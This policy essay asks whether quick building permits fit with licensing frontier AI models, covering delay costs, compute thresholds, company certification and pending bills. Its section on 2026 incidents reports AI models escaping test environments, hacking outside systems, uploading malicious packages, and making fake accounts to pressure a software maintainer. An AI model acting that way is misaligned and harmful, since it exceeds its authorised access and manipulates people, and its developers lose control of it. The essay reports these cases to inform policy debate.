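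None of this shows how much of the money the company loses for good, which depends on when the model goes out of date. If its rivals and its own next model are delayed just as long, the new model still sells for as many months, and the revenue arrives late. At 10% annual interest, receiving $0.57 billion one month late costs about $5 million. But if the model goes out of date on a fixed day, the company permanently loses a month of sales. Chilson says models often last 10 to 15 months, so a month would be 7% to 10% of a model's life. If nearly all the extra money comes in the first four months, the lost month could account for a quarter of the total.

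Ball has a point that a month of delay can do more damage to an AI company than to a utility. A power line lasts for decades, so a late start mostly postpones its revenue, while a model released late may never make up the revenue it lost. But the argument over AI models is about delays of weeks, far shorter than the thirteen years that Cardinal-Hickory Creek took.

A delay that affects only one company is worse for it, because customers can go to its competitors. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion. On the same 10% assumption, the company missed about $0.24 billion. Its revenue still grew by about 144% that quarter.

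The larger damage may have been to investors' confidence. FutureSearch, which published forecasts of Anthropic's stock market listing, thought lost demand mattered less than Anthropic having to tell investors that the government could switch off its top product on short notice. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. A license with published criteria and a deadline would hurt investors' confidence less than the June order did, even if it made every company wait.

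### Data centers for a worldwide market

Ball also argues that tight limits on who can use AI models would discourage construction. Companies are building data centers because they expect to sell AI to the whole world. Nobody, Ball writes, would spend $100 billion on data centers to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might approve. If officials restrict models that tightly, the United States will have built too much, as skeptics predicted, though not for the reason they gave. Investors might then also abandon the nuclear plants, gas projects and battery factories that depend on demand from AI.

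If so, the government would be making it easier to build data centers while taking away their customers. Anthropic's filing shows that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can pay only if sales keep growing quickly. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026).

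But this argument applies to limits on who may use a model, and a license need not impose them. A data center runs many models over its life. Even if each one reaches the world market a month late, the data center can still serve that market, and it can run older models in the meantime. Anthropic still reported those commitments in November, after the June restrictions, though it may have signed many of them earlier.

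The argument would be much stronger against a license that allowed sales only to approved customers or only to Americans. It also applies when a government might impose such limits without warning, because lenders must weigh that risk before construction. Congress has just limited that risk for power lines, but not for AI models.

### Models that an American license cannot reach

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. An American license would not stop Chinese developers from publishing them. TIME reports that Thierer doubts China would follow the same rules. On this view, a license would delay American companies without preventing the dangerous ability from becoming available.

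The government could try to restrict the foreign models too. Masnick (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter against restricting open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, after people noticed they were missing. Anthropic had not signed when Masnick wrote. A ban would be hard to enforce, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights on their own computer, and it would extend a rule meant for a few large companies to everyone who downloads a model.

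The objection matters more the longer the review takes. If Chinese models are six months behind, a one-month review still leaves American companies five months ahead. Those months are useful for security as well as profit, because software companies can fix the flaws a new model finds, before everyone else has a similar model. A review that lasted longer than the gap between Chinese and American models would be hard to defend, since Americans could download an equally capable foreign model while their government was still examining the domestic one. The gap therefore sets a rough upper limit on any useful delay, and if it closes, licensing American models will achieve very little.

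### Rules on use, lawsuits and resilience

Some of these writers still want the government to play a role in AI. Chilson supports voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer networks. Frazier and Ball have proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme, discussed on Lawfare, in which CAISI would test models. The title of Pethokoukis (2026), *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, summarizes the general approach. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, also wants the government to provide public computing power and data so that universities and startups can build their own models.

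The usual proposal for binding rules is to regulate what people do with AI. A hospital that used a model to read scans would follow medical rules, and a bank would follow lending rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) explains that advocates of this approach want to leave developers free to experiment, although the paper itself favors regulating the largest developers as companies. Rules on use also work when the model is foreign, since an American hospital has to obey them whichever model it runs. They do much less about a criminal who uses a model to attack the hospital, because hacking is already illegal and hackers ignore the law.

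Lyons relies on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations to make them behave responsibly. Anthropic restricted Mythos without a government order and gave selected companies access so that they could improve their defenses, but this is only one decision by one company. Lyons expects litigation to push others the same way, but Chilson and Smith would limit developers' liability for damage that other people do with their models and hold the businesses that deploy them responsible instead. If Congress took that advice, much of the legal pressure Lyons counts on would disappear. Even if Congress rejected it, a court could not collect more than a company has.

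In an interview quoted by Encode, an AI advocacy group, Thierer says that American technology policy has traditionally been "ex-post and responsive". R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* includes his argument that the country never had a "Federal Internet Agency" and does not need a Department of AI. Waiting for harm before regulating works when the first harm is small enough to learn from, but Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that people tend to notice exponential trends too late. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less common than flu, and the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade.

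The remaining proposal is to make society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Ball's examples of this work include repairing software in critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and watching for new diseases. Resilience suits the abundance agenda well because it requires the government to build things and become better at its job.

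Resilience, unlike a license, also protects against foreign models and against domestic ones that a reviewer wrongly approved. But building it takes time. Kapoor and colleagues, who want a broad set of defenses, accept that slowing change can provide some of that time, though they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their approach could therefore include a short wait before a dangerous model's release, provided that somebody used the time to fix the software.

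## The case for building freely while licensing the most dangerous AI models

Chilson and Ball start with how an approval requirement affects officials and companies, while people who support both quick building permits and AI licenses start with the harm it could prevent. These supporters think a rule is worth having if it prevents a lot of damage for each month of delay it causes. They think most building permits fail that test, but a license for the most dangerous models would pass it.

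### Harm prevented per month of delay

The harm from building apartments next to a train station is limited and falls on people who live within a few blocks, and the city can add a bus or a traffic light afterwards. Californians have objected to new housing because it cast shadows, reflected too much sunlight, worsened traffic or used up free street parking, according to Mother Jones. Some of these complaints are fair, but three years of hearings would prevent very little harm and would keep a few hundred households waiting for a home.

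A dangerous AI model could do far more damage. If it taught an amateur to make a virus that spreads from person to person, the virus could kill people anywhere in the world. A developer that had published the model's weights could not recall them. A month of review before release might prevent that harm.

The case for building freely and the case for licensing frontier models both rest on comparing the harm a review is expected to prevent with the harm caused by the delay. The expected benefit is the size of the possible harm multiplied by how much the review lowers its probability. An apartment block can do little harm and often waits for years, while a frontier model might do enormous harm and wait 30 days. Someone can therefore consistently oppose requiring approval for the apartment block and support requiring it for the model.

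The pro-housing writer Matthew Yglesias makes a similar distinction within housing policy. In his newsletter Slow Boring, he says he has mostly written about land use instead of building codes because trade-offs between cost and safety are less clear-cut than the case against arbitrary height limits. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, makes the distinction within AI policy. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is skeptical of AI regulation in general but supports narrow laws aimed at disasters that could kill hundreds of people or more.

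The contrast between buildings and AI is somewhat overstated, though. Some building does permanent damage, which is why NEPA requires agencies to list any irreversible commitment of resources. A dam, for example, can flood the last habitat of a fish species. And most harm from AI models is local and repairable. So the argument supports prior approval for anything that could do vast and permanent harm, including a few physical projects, but it doesn't support licensing ordinary AI products.

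### Fewer applicants and fewer vetoes

Thousands of builders, many of them small, need permits. Frontier AI rules would cover far fewer companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Salib points out that a company that spends $100 million training a model can also afford to write a safety plan. But Ball warned that the number of companies covered could grow as training gets cheaper.

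AI developers might also face fewer veto points than builders do. A licensing act could leave the decision to one agency with technical staff, without the hearings and lawsuits. Two state bills on frontier AI, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, barred private parties from suing, and Salib praises this for keeping out the kind of vexatious lawsuits that NIMBYs bring.

But that advantage depends on how legislators write the law. Although NEPA's text does not mention lawsuits, courts allowed opponents to sue under the general law governing federal agencies, and the litigation grew. If a licensing act also failed to address lawsuits, competitors or advocacy groups could sue over approvals.

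### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, it became harder for skeptics to call the harm from AI hypothetical. OpenAI revealed that month that its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The company was Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Rep. Lieu's office.

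Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins of its own between July 30 and September 9. It had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions.

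The UK AI Security Institute found evidence that the models would have attacked even if they had believed a real person was there. In one of the institute's own tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person.

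These cases show that models can do unauthorized damage outside a laboratory and that several leading companies failed to contain them, but not that a model can cause a catastrophe. The victims could repair their systems, so the harm was more like that from a badly run building site than from a pandemic. The testers had also often given the models hacking tasks and, in the British case, had switched off some safeguards.

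The incidents are also weak support for a license to release, because they happened during tests. A developer that needs permission to sell a model can still test it in a poorly contained environment. A mandatory review could even add to the risk, because the reviewer would have to run more such tests. Rules on containment, or a license to train, would address the problem more directly.

Congress's first response was a bill to stop models that are already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. The bill would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

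Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that controls like these would speed up AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in a statement released by Rep. Lieu's office, adding that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. If he is right, the government and developers would want the same thing. Some customers, such as hospitals, might well prefer a system they can stop. But if customers care that much, developers have good reason to add shutdown controls without a law, and Beall's argument gives no reason to make them wait for a license.

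### Scott Wiener's two sets of laws

Scott Wiener, a California state senator elected to Congress in November 2026, has done more than anyone else to put both halves of this view into law. Klein said on a podcast that Wiener was a big reason the housing debate had moved.

His housing laws limit officials' discretion. SB 35, from 2017, requires cities that have fallen behind on state housing targets to approve apartment projects that meet the written zoning and design standards, include some affordable homes and whose workers earn union-level wages. The state's environmental review law does not apply to these projects. The city has 60 or 90 days to object, depending on the project's size. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the project as meeting the standards.

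SB 79, a 2025 law, overrides city land use rules to allow large apartment buildings near public transit. Wiener had tried for eight years to pass a similar bill. SB 79 passed four of its six committees by one vote each, then passed the Senate by one vote after a Republican from Bakersfield realized she had not yet voted.

Builders still need permits under both laws. But now a project that meets the published rules gets one, and the state sets more of the rules.

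Wiener's AI bills require more of companies but let developers decide whether to release their models. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have been the first US law to require companies building large models to test them for safety, Fortune (2024) reported. It would also have required developers to plan for catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and made them liable for harm their models caused. Salib notes that neither this bill nor New York's required a particular safeguard, so each company could choose the ones that cost it least. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give false reassurance when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

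Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Sen. Wiener presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies in his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The companies must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. SB 53 drops its predecessor's requirement to test before release and its new liability. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

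SB 53 also has a pro-building part. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give universities and startups access to machines they could not afford. This is the state capacity side of the abundance agenda, though the cluster has not yet been built.

The program for his congressional campaign, *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform*, puts both halves in one document. It promises streamlined approvals for data centers that run on clean energy, along with a fee on new data centers to pay for power lines. It also proposes:

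- a federal body to oversee AI safety
- minimum safety standards, with independent third parties checking that developers meet them
- steep fines for breaking the standards
- court orders to stop development if a company breaks them repeatedly and willfully

This falls well short of licensing. A company could train and release a model without permission, and the government could stop it only after convincing a judge that it had deliberately broken the rules more than once. If the first violation were the catastrophic one, the court order would come too late. Wiener's record therefore shows that one politician can want both faster building and binding AI rules. It is weaker evidence on whether faster building is compatible with licensing, because he had not proposed licensing until recently.

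Wiener has since moved closer to this position. After the election he pointed to Representative Ro Khanna's bill as an example of the strong regulator he wants, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Lotz's *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026) reports that at an event on December 3 he asked Congress for "very strong action" within its first 100 days. He wants lawmakers to block AI that improves itself until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do, and to cap the computing power that companies may use for research, development and training.

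The cap fits badly with the rest of Wiener's career. It would limit quantity regardless of whether a particular model is safe, much as a height limit applies to a tower even if the tower would bother no one. Los Angeles cut its zoning capacity from 10.5 million people to 4.1 million in the 1970s, according to Mother Jones, and Wiener has spent years trying to undo limits like that. He would steer computing power toward consumer products and safety research, so data centers would keep many of their customers. But on the argument from harm, a license based on a review of each model would be easier to defend than a cap on all of them.

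### From an early licensing design to Khanna's agency

Researchers made the case for licensing frontier models before any politician had a detailed bill. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers find it hard to make a released model reliably safe. And a model can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals it. Each is a reason to act before release, since acting afterwards may not work.

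The paper proposed that government help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure they comply. It treated licensing as one way to enforce the standards, along with giving a regulator power to punish violations. The standards were fairly modest and included assessing risks before release, letting outsiders examine the model, and watching for problems afterwards. SB 1047 and SB 53 included much of this program but did not require a license.

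Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would restore licensing. According to CNBC's account, as summarized in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), a new federal agency would write safety rules and license both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. The bill would ban self-improving models until federal guardrails exist and the agency gives its approval. CNBC's account relies on a summary from Khanna, so the bill's text could differ.

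Other proposals in Congress are mostly milder. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and incident reports. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A stricter bill, described by Sen. Sanders's office, would ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new agency has a process for reviewing models.

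Under Khanna's agency, a company would need one approval to train a model, another to deploy it, and an insurer, rather than the single expert reviewer that the compatibility view promises. An insurer that could not put a price on a catastrophe might refuse to cover one, and would then be able to block a model even though no one had decided to give it that power. Insurance would protect victims if a developer went bankrupt, but for licensed models to reach the market, Congress would have to limit the coverage it required or offer public insurance above some amount.

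Khanna does not support building freely, either. In August he introduced a Data Center Bill of Rights, a resolution that would let communities reject any proposed data center and let states pause new ones, according to his office's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026). It would also require an independent impact report before approval and ban data centers within 2,500 feet of homes. These provisions would create many new ways to block a kind of building whose harms are mostly local. Someone could still support his licensing agency without the rest, but the most detailed licensing proposal now in Congress comes from a politician who rejects the pro-building half of the compatibility view.

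### The second staircase

A rule meant to prevent deadly, irreversible harm can still be a bad rule. Almost everywhere in the United States, an apartment building must give each home access to two staircases in case of fire. Yglesias explains that architects therefore put a staircase at each end of a long corridor and line both sides with apartments. The corridor wastes space, most apartments get windows on only one side, and the design pays off mainly in large buildings, so small plots stay empty.

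A second staircase may not save enough lives to justify requiring one. Germany allows a single staircase in buildings up to 22 meters high, and in taller ones that have extra fire protection. Yglesias cites testimony by Emily Hamilton of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, that the United States has a relatively weak fire safety record overall. Two staircases at the ends of a long corridor may be little safer than one close by.

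England decided to require a second staircase in new tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In *Housing Roundup #14*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the housing writer Samuel Hughes as saying that the government's own analysis put the rule's costs at 294 times its benefits. Even if that analysis missed most of the benefits, the rule would still look poor. Mowshowitz would let residents sign a waiver and accept the fire risk. Yet he also supported SB 1047. A resident can accept a risk for one household, but an engineered virus would harm people who had not agreed to the risk.

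So however terrible the harm, a license passes the test only if its supporters can show that the review would prevent some of that harm without imposing an unreasonable burden. Critics of the staircase rule can estimate whether it is worthwhile because fires happen every year and other countries have different rules. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and the first serious one could easily prompt a rule that is as hard to justify as the second staircase.

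### A probability nobody can check

The table estimates roughly how often a review would have to prevent a disaster to be worth its cost, and shows how much depends on the missing numbers. It assumes a one-month review costs a developer and its customers $2 billion, more than three times the $0.57 billion in delayed revenue estimated above for Anthropic. It values preventing one death at about $13 million, the figure American transport officials use.

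| Size of the disaster | Value of preventing it | The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $1.3 billion | Never, even if each review prevents one |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion | One disaster in every 65 reviews |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | One disaster in every 6,500 reviews |

At 20 frontier models a year, the top of Belfield's range, 65 reviews would take a little over three years and 6,500 would take 325. A month's delay is therefore hard to justify for disasters near the RAISE Act's minimum of about 100 deaths, but easy to justify for a pandemic, even if reviews would prevent one only once in several centuries. The case for licensing depends almost entirely on the largest disasters, which nobody has seen yet.

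Some people who build these models think the danger is far greater. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over 200 models and a review catches one dangerous model in ten, each review would be worth about $5 trillion. It would pay for itself even if Hubinger's guess were a thousand times too high.

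But the same arithmetic would also justify delaying every model by 200 years. Once the calculation includes extinction, it justifies nearly any delay, so a regulator can't use it to decide when to stop waiting. Hubinger's figure is also one insider's judgment, with no record of past catastrophes to check it against. People who think the probability is close to zero have no such record either, and they are asking the public to bear the risk if they are wrong.

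Congress can control delay much more easily than the probability of disaster, because it can decide how long a review lasts but cannot know how much harm the review will prevent. SB 35 limits delay for housing by treating a late answer as approval. If Congress copied that rule for AI, a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency missed its deadline. If release still required the agency's approval, developers would need another way to get an answer, such as a court that could order the agency to decide. A court-enforced deadline would keep the license, but it would work only if the agency had enough skilled staff to finish on time.

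## Compute thresholds and the case for certifying companies instead of models

A licensing law has to say which models need a license. Most rules for frontier AI use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rules apply. A developer can work out that amount before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists. Much of the argument that an AI license would be less burdensome than a building permit also depends on the threshold, because it keeps the number of applicants small.

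Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, and it is becoming a worse one. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would focus less on individual models and regulate the companies that make them.

### Counting operations

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The standard estimate for a language model is:

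training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next and about four more to correct the model.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP to train. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in American rules. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

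A training run of 10^26 operations would cost nearly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. By setting the threshold at 10^26, a regulator can therefore leave out almost every university and startup without examining any of their models.

Several rules add a test of the company's size:

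| Rule | Training compute | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill), "large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
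| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

The European threshold only creates a presumption. A company can argue that a model above it is less dangerous than presumed, and the European Commission can add models that fall below it.

None of these rules requires a license. They impose duties such as safety plans, incident reports and audits, so a badly placed threshold mostly creates unnecessary paperwork or exempts a model that deserved attention. Under a licensing law, the same mistake could keep a harmless model off the market.

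### How many models cross the line

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of models added to grow each year.

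Belfield's estimate that licensing would be a light burden assumed at most 20 training runs a year. The number of runs above a fixed compute threshold could exceed that within a few years. Cities issue more building permits than that, but each frontier model would need scarce experts to review it.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold. A rule that covered only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the agency's workload steady. But a model could need a license one year while an equally capable model, just as dangerous in the way that worried the government, could be exempt two years later.

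### Dangerous models below the line, ordinary models above it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a company could train a model with that ability without crossing any American threshold.

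Some capable models were already below the compute threshold in 2024. That September, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Models like these do better when they have more time to reason about a question, but a training-compute threshold doesn't count the computation they use to do so.

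Another example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Only those 37 billion count in the estimate of training compute, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding.

As training budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed any fixed compute threshold. If the price of computation halved, the $140 million training run above would cost $70 million, and in a few years a company might spend that on a model for answering customers' questions. Critics of SB 1047 raised this objection, and its sponsors responded by adding the $100 million cost test. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the government's few technical experts would spend their time on models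 that nobody fears.

These two failures can happen at the same time, and moving the threshold makes one of them worse. Raising it exempts the customer service model along with any small model that has learned to hack, while lowering it covers both.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with only one of the failures. The bill would have the Commerce Department review the thresholds at least every two years and allow it to raise them but not lower them. This should please people who fear that rules spread, since the department could never extend this one to smaller companies by lowering the thresholds. But if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models, the department would be unable to respond unless Congress passed another law.

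Lawyers would also have to agree on what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used for failed experiments or to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count. Two states could set the same threshold in law and still disagree about which models it covers, and a company just below the threshold would have a reason to choose the more favorable definition. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original training run.

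A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, instead of using compute as a stand-in. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, and most public knowledge about them comes from developers' own tests. Requiring outside tests would reduce this problem, but the law would still have to specify which models to test.

That is why thresholds remain in use despite these complaints. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call them "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to plan for updating the number and for replacing the measure itself if it stops working.

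### Supervising the developer like a bank

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation for AI developers, meaning rules that apply to a company because of its size or activity. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Bank regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve each medicine, which rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

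One reason to certify companies instead of models is that a model is hard to define. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a rule applied to every new model, regulators would have to decide which changes made a model new, much as a city must decide which renovations need a permit. Ball expects this to get harder, because models may eventually change daily and differ for every user.

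The other reason to certify companies is that much of the risk arises inside them, where a rule about releases does not apply. A foreign government could steal a training method from a careless developer. An employee could sabotage its safety systems. A developer could also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or to build better models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own review, but the company could still create a serious danger by using them together.

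The 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests, support this part of their argument. A regulator that supervised the whole company could have asked how it separated its test systems from the internet.

Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. A developer might try to split itself into smaller firms to stay under $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

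The spending test works better without a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both, so a lab that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would avoid those duties, however capable the models it used internally. A focus on internal use matters most for that type of developer.

Regulating companies would fix only some of the errors that compute thresholds cause. It would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI is a large company, and leave out an ordinary business that trained a big model for customer service. It would miss a dangerous model from a small developer and might well miss one from a foreign lab with a modest budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if highly dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits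 on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

Their paper leaves open how strict the rules should be. It says entity-based regulation could simply require developers to publish safety information, or could resemble the supervision of nuclear plants, which need operating licenses and constant inspection. Under the stricter version, a developer would still need a license to operate, but it would not have to wait for approval each time it finished a model.

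### Ball's proposal, step by step

Ball developed the idea in more detail in June 2026. He has a stake in the outcome, because he joined OpenAI in July and is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes the private auditors he recommends. He disclosed the affiliation and his upcoming job in *What Should Be Done*, and presented the proposal as his own.

The plan works roughly like this:

1. Each large lab publishes a framework that explains how it tests for and limits severe risks. California, New York and Illinois already require this, and Ball would make it a federal duty.
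2. A private auditor checks whether the lab follows its framework. It also examines how the lab controls recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.
3. A federal agency or an appointed council decides which auditors to trust. Different auditors could specialize in hacking, biology or the lab's internal decisions.
4. A lab that passes receives a certificate, which brings legal or commercial advantages.
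5. After a few years of audits, the auditors or a government agency use what they have learned to write common safety standards.

Fathom calls these auditors independent verification organizations. Ball wants them to be private because the government struggles to pay AI experts what they could earn elsewhere or to buy computing power quickly. He also expects auditing to change, perhaps to continuous AI-assisted checks, and thinks private bodies would adapt faster. Foreign regulators might accept their findings more readily than those of an American agency whose politics change with each election. National security agencies could still test models for threats they understand better than anyone else.

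The fourth step determines whether this is licensing, and Ball offers several possibilities for it. The government could require labs to hold a certificate to operate, which would be a license issued by a private auditor. It could instead give certified labs some protection from lawsuits (a safe harbor), or buy AI only from them. Under either of these options an uncertified lab could keep working, though Ball expects it would struggle to find insurance and few large corporations would use its models. A voluntary certificate might therefore become nearly compulsory without any official refusing permission.

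Certifying companies would appeal to supporters of faster building because the government would approve each firm once instead of approving every product. Cities similarly license contractors, although a contractor usually still needs a permit for each building. Under Ball's plan, a certified lab would not need a permit for each model, which would eliminate the 30-day waits discussed earlier. But the government would also lose the chance to stop a particular model before it reached the public, which is what people who fear an engineered virus most want from a license.

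### The House bills and OpenAI's blueprint

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released something close to this plan in early June. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Violations could cost a developer $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

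According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, audits were already the main distinguishing feature of Illinois's new law, and the draft would expand them considerably. The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had kept its promises.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the broader draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of licensing auditors and divide developers into the tiers shown above. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed auditor to assess their safeguards continuously and report at least every six months. The assessment would include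 models they use only internally.

After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to fix any problems. The auditor would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government its framework, a summary of the report's key findings and the auditor's opinion of the plan. It would also publish a version of the report with sensitive details removed.

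Developers would not have to wait for any of this before releasing a model. A large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, but this is registration because it would only have to file and pay. An auditor that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding such a risk, but this power to block stops short of licensing.

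The bill has few provisions for an unfavorable audit when the danger is not imminent. Its section on licensed auditors sets fines for developers that fail to hire an auditor, give it access or report honestly. It sets no fine for failing the assessment, although Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, a developer could publish an unfavorable report and continue its work, leaving customers and insurers to decide how to respond.

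OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also includes annual audits and the government test described earlier, and would have CAISI certify outside organizations to assess labs' security and their progress toward self-improving AI. Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology who annotated the blueprint line by line, points out that the testing requirement lapses at a deadline, so it constrains labs least when the agency is busiest. Khan would consider a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Anthropic published a different plan eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

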